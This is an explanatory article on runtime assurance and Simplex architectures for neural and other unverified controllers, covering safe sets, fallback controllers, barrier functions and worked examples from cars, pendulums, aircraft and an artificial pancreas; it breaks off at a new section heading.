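# Runtime Assurance and Simplex Architectures for Learned Controllers, and What a Safety Monitor Must Know About People

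## How a monitor and a fallback keep an untrusted controller safe

Runtime assurance is a control engineering technique for running a machine under a controller that nobody has managed to verify. A simpler mechanism between the controller and the machine checks each command as the system runs, lets the safe ones through, and replaces or alters the rest. Engineers have used the technique on aircraft, spacecraft, cars, walking robots and robot arms, and interest in it has grown as neural networks take over more control tasks.

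Designers use this arrangement because complex controllers are hard to certify. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" only at about one in a billion flight hours, and anyone putting a new controller on a passenger aircraft has to argue that it meets a standard of that kind. Engineers can sometimes do this for a simple control law, but rarely for a large neural network, which would also need a new argument after every retraining. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe leaving the complicated controller unverified and instead verifying a small component that can override it. They also advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller can meet the requirements, because the extra machinery costs money and adds parts that can fail.

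### The parts

Control engineers call the machine being controlled the plant. The primary controller normally runs the plant, and can be a person, a conventional program, or a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that a machine-learning system has acquired by training. The fallback is a second controller, or just a fixed manoeuvre such as braking to a stop, used only to keep the plant safe. A monitor checks whether to allow the primary controller's next command. Decision logic then sends the plant either that command or the fallback's. The same piece of software often does both the checking and the switching.

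A safety filter is any mechanism that passes safe commands and changes unsafe ones at run time. A safety filter that switches outright between the primary controller and a fallback is called a Simplex architecture, after a design by the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues. As *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, runtime assurance requires a backup and a condition for switching to it, and a warning light supplies only the condition.

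This arrangement does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands. The monitor receives only the command, such as an acceleration, and tests what it would do to the plant. If an expert driver and a badly trained network request the same acceleration in the same situation, the result of the test is the same. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), in *The Safety Filter*, prove a general theorem that the system stays safe for every possible primary controller if two conditions hold. The monitor must accept the fallback at the starting state, and from then on, whenever the fallback passes the monitor's test, the filter must block every command that fails it. A worse controller makes the system perform worse and causes more interruptions, but it does not make the system less safe. The fallback may never have to act, since the filter only has to preserve the option of using it.

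### Why breaking no rule is not yet safety

The theorem needs an exact definition of "safe" that covers the plant's future as well as its present state. Designers first define a failure set, the states that count as harm and that the plant must never reach. All other states form the constraint set, where the plant is not currently breaking any safety rule. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which some controller can keep the plant inside the constraint set for all future time.

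A car driving straight at a wall shows the difference, and Hobbs and colleagues use it as their standard example. Put the wall at position zero and let x1 be the car's position, which is negative as long as the car has not reached the wall. Let x2 be its speed towards the wall. The controller chooses an acceleration between −1 (full braking) and 1. A car that brakes at 1 from speed x2 needs x2 seconds to stop, and in that time it covers x2²/2 units of road. It has −x1 units available. So it can stop in time exactly when x2²/2 is no larger than −x1, which rearranges to

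−2·x1 − x2² ≥ 0.

(The test applies only while the car moves towards the wall. A car that is backing away from it is safe at any speed.)

At 8 units from the wall, the condition is 16 − x2² ≥ 0, so the highest safe speed is 4. Suppose the car is doing 5. It hasn't broken the rule "do not touch the wall", but it needs 12.5 units to stop and has only 8. Even if it brakes fully from this moment, it will hit the wall at speed 3, so no controller can avoid the collision. A monitor that watched only for broken rules would not react until the impact.

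The boundary of the safe set depends on what the fallback can do. With brakes half as strong, the highest safe speed at 8 units drops to about 2.8. The boundary also depends on how much of the truly safe region the designer can identify. Some safe set is nearly always easy to find, since a robot that never moves will never run into anything, but Hsu and colleagues observe that customers may not be satisfied with such a robot. It is harder to find a safe set large enough for the machine to do useful work in.

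### The switching rule and its proof

Suppose the designer has a safe set and a fallback that, from any state in the set, keeps the plant in the set for the next step. Such a set is called invariant under the fallback. The monitor applies the switching rule once per control cycle, perhaps ten times a second. It uses the current state and the primary controller's requested command to compute where the plant would be one cycle later. The plant gets the requested command if that next state is in the safe set, and the fallback's command otherwise.

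If the plant is in the safe set now, it will still be there one cycle later. If the requested command passes, the monitor has just checked that it keeps the next state in the safe set. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the next state is in the safe set because the set is invariant under the fallback. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle, so the plant never leaves the safe set. Since the safe set lies inside the constraint set, the plant never breaks the rule.

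The argument holds only if the system starts inside the set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) attaches this condition to safety filters in general. The proof does not cover the car that is already travelling at speed 5 at 8 units, because that car starts outside the set.

Designers usually have the fallback act a little early. Write h for the quantity −2·x1 − x2², the room that the car has left. The fallback should take over when h ≤ ε, where ε is some small positive margin. (The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues prints the corresponding inequality the other way round. Taken literally, that would run the fallback deep inside the safe set and give control back at the edge.)

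Although the proof never mentions how the primary controller works, it does assume that the controller has no other route to the brakes and the throttle. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint, call this the no-bypass rule, and they identify a subtler way for the independence to fail. Suppose that the monitor's check is a statistical test which wrongly admits 5% of dangerous commands. Many modern planners respond to a refusal by proposing something else. If ten proposals in a row are all dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty proposals it is 92%. No hostile intent comes into it, only persistence. (Errors that always coincide would produce no such inflation, so the figures depend on the independence.)

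Their remedy is to have the monitor define the whole set of acceptable commands in advance, with a bound on the probability that the set contains any dangerous ones. How many times the controller tries and how it chooses then make no difference. They prove that, given a sound fallback and no way to bypass the monitor, the resulting bound on violations holds for any replacement controller, even a hostile one installed halfway through a run. An exact calculation like the one for the car avoids the retry problem without this remedy, provided that the sensors measure position and speed correctly.

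### Computing the safe set in advance, or simulating the fallback

The car's formula fits on one line, but most plants have no formula that short. One option is to compute the safe set before the machine runs by treating the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent who picks the worst possible disturbances. A computer works backwards in time over a grid of states and finds those from which the controller can always keep the machine safe. The run-time check is then little more than a lookup. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general systems at about six continuous ones. Methods that need less computation tend to give smaller safe sets, so the monitor interferes more than it has to.

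The monitor can instead simulate the fallback while the machine is running. At each cycle it computes the state that the requested command would lead to, then simulates the fallback from there. The command passes if the simulated plant breaks no rule on the way and ends in a small region that the designer already knows to be safe, such as standing still. For example, if the car is 8 units from the wall at speed 3, full acceleration for a tenth of a second would put it 7.695 units from the wall at speed 3.1. In the simulation, the brakes then stop it after another 4.8 units, about 2.9 units from the wall, so the command passes. A simulation of a few seconds is enough to guarantee safety indefinitely, because a car at rest can remain at rest.

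When a command fails this test, the plant can still escape, because the monitor confirmed an escape from the present state one cycle earlier. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that, with simulation, even the component that plans the escapes therefore need not be trustworthy and can be a neural network. If it fails to produce a good new plan, the plant follows the last plan that the monitor checked.

A simulation's forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they run, and a simulation that samples the path at intervals can miss a violation between two samples. But simulation adapts more easily to change. When an obstacle moves, the designer of a precomputed safe set may have to compute it again, whereas a simulating monitor only needs the obstacle's new position.

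### Switching, altering, and giving control back

A switch is abrupt. The car either accelerates as requested or brakes as hard as it can. The usual alternative leaves the primary controller in charge and changes its command by the smallest amount that safety requires. At every cycle a solver looks for the acceleration u that

minimises (u − u_requested)², subject to (rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0.

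This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is a square and the condition is linear in u. The designer picks the function α, which is zero at zero and increases from there. The condition limits how fast the remaining room h can shrink. The limit gets stricter as h gets smaller, and at the edge of the safe set h may not shrink at all. If there is always an available command that meets the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

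For the car, h changes at the rate −2·x2·(1 + u). The comparison of the two methods below uses the simplest choice, α(h) = h. The primary controller keeps requesting full acceleration at 8 units from the wall, and the switching rule has a cycle of a tenth of a second.

| Speed | Room left, h | Acceleration after the switching rule | Acceleration after minimal alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
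| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | 1 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The filter that alters commands starts to moderate them well before the edge, while the switch does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A different α would move the point at which the filter begins to act. The filter's gentler behaviour requires derivatives, more computing, and a solver that answers in time. Solvers sometimes find no answer, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the things that such a filter needs. Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter relies on a fallback, at least implicitly.

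A switching design must also specify when the primary controller regains control of the plant. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the danger condition ends. In a car, if the primary controller is still commanding full acceleration, the condition immediately recurs, and the car alternates between throttle and brake several times a second. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out actuators and upsets passengers. A latched design keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition holds: some time has passed, the plant has reached a particular position, or a human operator has looked at the problem and approved the return. Latching stops the chatter but prolongs whatever effect the fallback has on the people around it.

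### What the guarantee rests on

The proof so far covers a model of a car. It applies to a real car only if certain operating assumptions hold, and most of the later problems with runtime assurance start with one of these assumptions.

The model has to cover how the plant and its surroundings can vary, such as when brakes wear or roads get wet. Engineers represent this variation with a disturbance term that can take any value within stated bounds, and they prove safety for all of those values. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not cover an abrupt change beyond the bounds.

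The mathematics usually treats people as another disturbance. Suppose the wall is replaced by a pedestrian who may walk towards the car at up to 1 unit per second. The car still takes x2 seconds to stop, and in that time the pedestrian can come x2 units closer, so the gap must be at least x2²/2 + x2. At 8 units, the highest safe speed falls from 4 to about 3.1. The limit of 1 unit per second is a very simple model of human behaviour, and the guarantee depends on the pedestrian not exceeding it. If the pedestrian runs at 2 units per second, the highest safe speed at that distance is about 2.5.

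A robot in a crowd that allows for every movement people could physically make may find no path it can prove safe, so it stands still. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues review two ways to avoid it. An adaptive filter narrows the range of human actions it allows for, based on what it observes, but it generally can no longer guarantee safety for all future time unless the designers add further assumptions about how people behave. A probabilistic filter accepts a small chance of failure and is vulnerable whenever someone does something its prediction model rated as unlikely.

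The next assumption is that the monitor's measurements of position and speed are accurate and current. If a measurement is wrong, the monitor gets a wrong answer even when its calculation is correct. Building the monitor as a separate program does not help much if it uses the same sensors as the controller. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a case in which a safety filter fails along with the planner because both use the same corrupted camera stream. Delays cause errors too. At speed 4, a position reading that is half a second late misplaces the car by 2 units.

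The failure set has to capture the harm, because the proof only shows that the plant stays out of the states somebody listed. After the car has stopped, the pedestrian can keep walking and bump into it. If any contact counts as failure, a fallback that stops and stays stopped cannot guarantee safety against this pedestrian, however far away she starts. If only contact with a moving car counts, the proof holds. Choosing between these definitions is a judgement about responsibility that cannot be settled mathematically. A fallback can also cause a harm that nobody listed. A bus that brakes at full strength obeys the wall rule but may throw its standing passengers to the floor. Hobbs and colleagues call the missing property innocuity, which means that no part of the design should have an unacceptable effect on the larger system.

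Finally, the fallback must be reachable at every moment. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its designers have it circle in a safe area. Spacecraft use safe orbits. The architecture has no safe fallback if the machine has no such state or cannot reach it in time.

### False alarms and missed detections

A monitor can miss a danger and let the plant go on into harm (a missed detection), or interrupt a plant that was in no danger (a false alarm). Making ε larger guards against missed detections but produces more false alarms. With ε = 4, the fallback takes over at 8 units as soon as the car reaches a speed of about 3.5, although a driver who meant to brake could safely have gone up to 4.

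The right balance between missed detections and false alarms depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives. A lift should almost never fail to detect a person in the doorway, and a false alarm there does little harm because people can take the stairs. On a fighter, an unneeded recovery interrupts the mission, so false alarms must be very rare. Over time, false alarms also erode operators' confidence in the monitor, and they may switch it off.

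Better engineering can reduce both errors at once, but the sensors limit how far. Wan and colleagues prove this for two situations that call for different decisions but produce similar sensor readings. They show that three quantities always add up to at least 1: the risk that the monitor admits a dangerous command, the fraction of the time it withholds a safe one, and the difference between the readings, measured from 0 for identical to 1 for fully distinct. So if the readings are identical, a monitor that keeps its risk down to 1% can allow the safe command at most 1% of the time, however long it observes. This is a serious constraint for machines that work near people, because a person about to step into the road can look exactly like one waiting at the kerb.

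### Four questions about people

When people ride in the plant, stand next to it or talk to it, each operating assumption becomes a question about those people. The same four questions apply to a fighter aircraft and a chatbot.

In the pedestrian example, the monitor measures only a distance. Its calculation does not include the pedestrian's age, her attention or whether she has seen the car. It assumes that she walks no faster than 1 unit per second. Being struck by a moving car counts as harm, but being frightened by one that stops just short of her does not, and neither does an injury to somebody inside. The fallback, hard braking, is the best thing that could happen for the pedestrian, but it may injure the passenger standing in the bus, and it puts a sudden obstacle in front of a driver close behind.

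## The Simplex architecture and its neural successors

Simplex began as a way to change a machine's software while the machine runs. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and presented it in a 1998 conference paper, "The Simplex Architecture for Safe Online Control System Upgrades". It lets an engineer try a new controller on the real plant while the old one stays on standby. If the new controller has a bug and the old one takes over in time, the bug only reduces performance instead of destroying the plant.

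Sha gave the general argument in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The algorithms need not control a machine, and Sha illustrates the idea with two sorting programs.

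### A slow sort that guards a fast one

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a short 2008 position paper by Sha, explains how to use a fast program without trusting it. Suppose a programmer has two sorting programs. One is Bubble Sort, which runs through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until it finds none. It is slow but short enough to verify. The other program is much faster, but nobody can verify it.

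The fast program can reach the list only through a small verified component, which lets it move items but not change, add or delete them. When the program finishes, the component checks in one pass that the items are in order. If a timer expires before the program finishes, or the list fails the check, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead.

The ban on changing items matters as much as the check, because a program that threw the list away and returned "1, 2, 3" would pass a test for order alone. With tampering ruled out, only the order needs checking. For a list of 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while a good fast sort needs roughly 10,000 and Bubble Sort up to 499,500. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that it would still be correct if a person did the sorting. The worst-case running time is also known, because it is the deadline plus the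 time for the check and the worst-case time for Bubble Sort.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's own, turns the example into an exam question. Joe must write a sorting routine, and gets an A if it is correct and fast, a B if it is correct but slow, and an F if it is wrong. He knows Bubble Sort, but has only a 50% chance of getting the faster Quicksort right. If he hands in Quicksort alone, he is equally likely to get an A or an F. Adding the check and Bubble Sort turns the F into a B, provided he gets the check right.

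### Why a simple fallback instead of several complex versions

Engineers had another way to guard against bugs, which was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and let the versions vote. The University of Illinois slides give Sha's argument against it. He starts from three observations about software: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first ones, and every project has a finite budget. A simple formula that fits them is

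R = e^(−kCt/E),

where R is the probability that the program runs without failure for a time t, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant.

Suppose that a single version, given all the effort, has kCt/E = 0.1. It then works with probability e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. If three versions split the effort equally, each works with probability e^(−0.3), or 74.1%. A majority vote needs at least two of them to work, which happens with probability 83.3%, so splitting the effort makes the system less reliable.

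This result depends on the numbers chosen more than the slides suggest. If a single version would work more than about 95.6% of the time, three versions are more reliable under the same formula, and at 99% the vote cuts failures to about a quarter. But the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Teams working from the same specification can easily misread the same sentence or overlook the same awkward case, and a vote does not help when the majority is wrong. A longer mission also favours the single version, because t multiplies the complexity.

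Sha's alternative is to reduce the complexity, C. If the fallback is a tenth as complex as the full controller and each gets half of the budget, the fallback's exponent becomes −0.02, so it works with probability 98%. The complex controller now works with probability only 82%, but its failures reduce performance without compromising safety, as long as the monitor catches them. The fallback can be simpler because safety usually requires much less of a machine than good performance does. With power steering, for instance, the motor makes steering easier, but the driver must be able to steer even when the power fails, and a mechanical linkage is enough for that.

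Sha found the same arrangement in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is elaborate software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could fly it stably.

### Computing the switching region for a physical plant

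A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody knows what the correct command would have been. Sha therefore has the monitor check the state that the command leads to, and accept the command if the fallback can keep the plant stable from there. This check is weaker than the one on the list because it allows clumsy and wasteful commands, as long as the fallback can still recover from them.

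The monitor now needs a safe set for this particular fallback, meaning the states from which the fallback can recover. A classic test plant is a pendulum balanced upright on a motorised cart, which Seto, Sha and a colleague analysed in 1999. Its state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and rate of turn. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre and below 1 metre per second, the pendulum may lean by at most 15°, and the motor accepts at most 4.95 volts in either direction. The fallback sets the voltage to a weighted sum of the four state quantities, which brings the cart to rest at the centre with the pendulum upright.

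To find the safe set, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It is a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the fallback is in control, much like the energy of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The usual choice is

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where x is the list of the four quantities and P is a 4×4 matrix. If x changes at the rate Ax under the fallback, V changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. So V always falls if P makes that expression negative for every x other than zero.

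The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around the resting point. Because V only falls under the fallback, the fallback can never carry the plant out of the ellipsoid. A solver searches for the fallback's weights and P together, so that V falls and the whole ellipsoid lies within the limits. These conditions take the form of linear matrix inequalities, which standard optimisation programs solve efficiently. At run time the monitor predicts the next state, computes its V with a few multiplications, and rejects the command if V exceeds 1.

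The matrix that Phan and colleagues print gives an example of such a region. Suppose the cart is at the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second, and the pendulum is leaning 5° but not turning. If the pendulum leans backwards, away from the direction of travel, V is 0.40 and the state is inside the region. If it leans forwards, V is 1.22 and the state is outside, although no limit has been broken. The cart would then have to speed up to catch the pendulum, and the fallback's formula gives 5.2 volts, more than the motor accepts.

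The region is also smaller than the rules permit. With the pendulum upright and still, the monitor accepts speeds at the centre only up to 0.67 metres per second, although the rule allows 1.

The check also requires knowing where the plant is. In 2004, Crenshaw was working with small laboratory cars that an overhead camera tracked, and the cars sometimes collided because the vision software got their positions wrong. She applied Simplex to the vision software. In her trials, the modified software located and identified the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also output a confidence level, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

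### Returning control to a neural network

In the early Simplex designs, a controller that made one unrecoverable request stayed disabled until somebody switched it back on. This suits a software upgrade, where engineers will want to find the bug anyway, but is less suited to a neural network, which may perform excellently for hours, make one bad request in an unusual situation, and then be useful again.

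The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the network while the fallback runs the plant, then returns control to it. During retraining, the network continues to propose commands, and a simulation carries out each one for one step. Retraining uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions. The network receives a large penalty for a proposal that the monitor would reject and a performance-based reward for any other. It regains control when it triggers no rejections in a simulation of a set number of steps, or when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. A poorly chosen return rule cannot let the plant leave the safe set, because the monitor still checks every command after the switch back.

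The penalty turned out to be essential. Phan and colleagues trained networks on the pendulum with two standard algorithms, for a million steps each. In one version of the training, the fallback's command replaced each unrecoverable one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own rejected command, with a penalty attached. They then tested each network without a fallback from 1,000 random starting states. The networks trained on replacements made an unrecoverable request in all 1,000 runs, and the networks trained with penalties in none. Probably the replacements hid the mistakes, so that a network never got a bad mark for its own proposals. (Shields, the filters used around reinforcement learning, often make such replacements.)

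They tested the whole architecture on a simulated rover, a disc 20 centimetres across that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. It had 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The monitor allowed a command if the rover could afterwards brake to a stop at least 20 centimetres from any obstacle, which at top speed required 41 centimetres of clearance. The network regained control only when the rover had 81 centimetres of clearance. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over 456 times and was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which gave one retraining update. The table shows how the network performed without the monitor or fallback from 1,000 random starting positions.

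| Training of the network | Made an unrecoverable request | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| Plus about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| Plus 71,000 updates of ordinary training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| Plus 3 million updates of ordinary training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining concentrates on states close to the switching boundary, where the network makes its mistakes, while ordinary training starts from random positions across the field. But 8 failures in 1,000 runs is still far too many for a machine that can hurt people, so the retrained network needs its monitor as much as before. The tests also used the same obstacle field as the training.

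### The artificial pancreas

In the other main experiment by Phan and colleagues, the plant is a human body. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose and runs an insulin pump. Here the primary controller was a neural network that set the pump's rate between meals, and the patient was a mathematical model with three variables:

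- G, the patient's blood glucose minus a reference value of 7.8 millimoles per litre
- I, the concentration of insulin in the blood
- x, the amount of insulin under the skin that has not yet reached the blood

With u for the pump's rate, the model is

rate of change of G = −p₁·G − p₂·I + p₃

rate of change of I = −kₑ·I + (kₐ/V_I)·x

rate of change of x = −kₐ·x + u.

The remaining letters are positive constants that differ from patient to patient. Insulin from the pump passes from the skin into the blood and lowers glucose only once it gets there. After the pump stops, the insulin still under the skin keeps entering the blood, so glucose can keep falling. Two patients may both have a glucose level of 6, well within the safe range of 4 to 11, but if one of them has just received a large dose, her glucose may fall below 4 whatever the pump does next.

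The monitor handles this the same way it handles a car approaching a wall. It predicts the state one step ahead under the network's requested dose, then simulates the patient from that state with the pump off until glucose begins to rise. If the lowest predicted glucose value is at least 4, the monitor allows the dose. Otherwise, the fallback turns the pump off, which is the most it can do because the pump cannot remove insulin.

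Phan and colleagues deliberately trained the network too little, for 107,000 steps. When they ran it with the monitor, 250 of the first 400 runs led to a switch, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. Tested alone from 1,000 starting states, the original network made an unrecoverable request every time and the retrained one never did. Its average reward was also 2.9 times as high. (The paper counts only 61 updates to the network, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each set off retraining.)

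The rule protects only against low glucose. The safe range has an upper limit of 11, and the network's reward falls when glucose rises above it, but the monitor does not enforce that limit and counts a patient at 20 as recoverable. A network that never delivered insulin would pass every check, because its requests would be identical to the fallback's. A person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin becomes dangerously ill within days. Low glucose is the more urgent danger, so there is a case for guarding against it first, but the safety proof does not cover high glucose.

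The timing of the return of control also matters more for the patient than for the rover. A fallback that kept control of the rover too long would only delay the journey. With the pump off, the patient's glucose settles above the reference value in this model, by an amount that varies between patients. A latched Simplex design would leave her without insulin until somebody re-enabled the controller. Phan and colleagues write that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, which is correct by their definition, but an early return of control is part of the patient's treatment.

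The model omits meals, exercise and illness, all of which affect glucose in daily life. It has no measurement errors, and it gives the monitor exact values for the insulin in the blood and under the skin, whereas a wearable sensor measures only glucose. The monitor has no input for whether the patient feels faint, has just eaten or is asleep.

Phan and colleagues mention that a network may perform badly because its training used constants that do not match the real patient. But the monitor also uses constants to simulate the patient, and if those are wrong in the same way, it will approve doses that it should reject.

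A patient can also be the primary controller. One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets people request more morphine after surgery by pressing a button. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, so the pump has to be safe however she uses the button. It treats her requests as possible faults, although they are also its best evidence of how much pain she is in.

### A fallback that nobody has verified

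The ellipsoid method works when the plant's equations and limits are linear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that there is no comparably direct way to construct a trusted fallback for other plants. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by software.) The paper's architecture also leaves the fallback unverified, and the monitor checks each of the fallback's plans at run time.

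In each cycle, the primary controller proposes one command and the fallback extends it into a sequence. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the plant violates no constraints during it and would violate none if the last command were repeated forever. The monitor stores an accepted sequence and sends its first command to the plant. If the sequence is rejected or the computation takes too long, the plant gets the next command from the previously stored sequence.

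As with the simulating monitor in the car example, a plant that starts with a safe plan can always follow the last plan that passed. But a monitor that rejected everything would keep the plant just as safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the primary controller is never overridden if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe continuation. Real fallbacks and monitors only approximate the last two conditions.

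They tried the design on simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle and all fly towards its centre at 807 feet per second, which would end in a collision. The fallback consists of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu gives advice about pairs of aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues had each aircraft run it against every other and follow the advice about the nearest. They required a separation of 1,500 feet. (The usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500.)

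With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks sent the aircraft on wide detours, with a minimum separation of 5,342 feet. Black-Box Simplex kept them much closer to the primary controller's straight paths, with a minimum separation of 1,600 feet. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed the circle in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, with a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet.

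The half-foot margin shows how closely the monitor follows its rule and how much the result depends on an exact simulation. Wind or a position error would use up that margin at once, although the aircraft would still be 1,000 feet from a near collision. Computing time also limits how far ahead the monitor can check. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating 15 aircraft one after another would cover only about 7 seconds of flight in each two-second cycle. A plan that takes longer to check is not dangerous, because the stored plan continues, but the primary controller's new plan is not used in that cycle.

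In a simpler test, 12 robots swapped places across a circle and had to stay more than 1.7 units apart. The monitor rejected 10 proposals, and the robots never came closer than 1.724 units. For a group of seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues also allowed for sensor errors and disturbances by computing every position each robot might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds.

### Deriving the switching condition automatically

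Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, return to a verified fallback but derive the monitor's test automatically. They start from a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall below zero while the fallback is in control. It corresponds to the remaining room in the example of the car and the wall. Optimisation programs can find such functions for many plants, including some with curved boundaries that an ellipsoid fits badly.

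The monitor has to know whether h will still be positive after one control cycle of length η if the requested command goes through. It estimates this with a Taylor series, which adds up the effects of h's present rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and so on:

predicted h = h + h′·η + h″·η²/2 + …

For the car at 8 units from the wall with speed 3 and full acceleration, h is 7, its rate of change is −12, and that rate is changing at −4. After a cycle of a tenth of a second, the predicted h is 7 − 1.2 − 0.02 = 5.78. This prediction is exact because the higher terms are zero. In general they are not, so Damare and colleagues compute in advance the largest error that stopping the series early can cause. The fallback takes over if the prediction minus this error is zero or less, or if the plant is so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not hold.

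The test plant was a microgrid, a small electricity network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator, modelled on an industrial simulator. The controller had to keep the solar panels' output within 3% of 480 volts, issuing a new command every 3.2 milliseconds. To test whether the monitor reacts too early, the experiment used a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over after an average of 127.4 steps, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have broken the limit at an average of 130.2 steps.

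They also searched for inputs that would trick the neural controller. From 100,000 starting states, they found between 5 and 8 such cases for each of three network configurations. The neural controller broke the voltage limit in all of these cases when it ran alone, and in none when the monitor was on. After retraining, the networks still failed from some of these states if the fallback had held control for 7 or 8 steps on average, but from none if it had held control for 11 or more. These results assume that the monitor's own readings are correct, and an attacker who could falsify those would not need to trick the network.

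### The limit on the primary controller's freedom

A verified fallback makes the system safe, but it also limits what the primary controller may do. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) criticize current designs for this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. A fallback's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is sure to bring the plant back to its target. The monitor must reject any command that leads outside the part of this region that the designer has proven. The more capable the primary controller, the more performance is lost by excluding the unproven part.

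Ellipsoids cause much of the problem. An ellipsoid is symmetrical, but a fallback may recover from a large error on one side and only a small one on the other. A single ellipsoid must also hold for every condition the plant might meet. For a robot following a path, the same region must be safe for left bends, right bends and straight stretches, even when the path ahead is straight. Checking plans at run time, as Black-Box Simplex does, avoids much of this problem, but Jäger and colleagues object that a small on-board computer may not finish the check in time.

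At design time, the method starts with an ellipsoid that is valid for all bends. It then divides the surrounding states into cells and computes, for each cell and each range of curvature, whether the fallback keeps the robot within its limits and brings it into the ellipsoid. It splits any cell that fails in half and tests each half. At run time, the monitor uses only the cells that are valid for all the upcoming curvatures.

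They also give the robot several fallbacks, with different speeds and lookahead distances along the path. The monitor accepts a command if at least one fallback could recover from the resulting state. For example, a car might have one fallback that brakes and another that swerves. When the car can no longer stop in time, it may still be safe if it can steer clear, but a monitor that checked only braking would have intervened earlier. During a recovery, the robot can switch to a faster fallback as soon as the state allows it.

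Jäger and colleagues report that the system kept a real robot safe when they injected faults and when a network trained by imitation learning controlled it. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. According to the proof, the monitor needs to look only one step ahead, and this held in a simulation that used the same equations. The team had to find by experiment how far ahead it must look in a more realistic simulator, which includes effects that the equations leave out, so the guarantee on the physical robot rests partly on testing.

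The robot is meant to deliver parcels along pavements. Its monitor uses two variables, the distance from the planned path and the angle to it, and harm means straying more than 1 metre sideways. Neither variable represents a pedestrian standing on the path, so any protection for her has to come from another part of the robot.

To account for a pedestrian, the monitor would need a component that recognises people, and such components are now usually neural networks. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data, such as those that interpret images and text. The agenda keeps Simplex as the layer that protects the system while it runs, and uses foundation models to help describe the surroundings but not to control the machine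 directly. A component that reports a pedestrian should also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its judgement is reliable.

The monitor then needs a threshold for how much uncertainty is acceptable. For the pendulum, the threshold V = 1 followed from the mathematics, but no such calculation gives the confidence level at which a car should stop treating a shape at the kerb as a lamp post. Zheng and colleagues propose setting such thresholds by systematic testing near known failures, and they state that thresholds found this way are not formal guarantees.

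## Automatic override in aircraft

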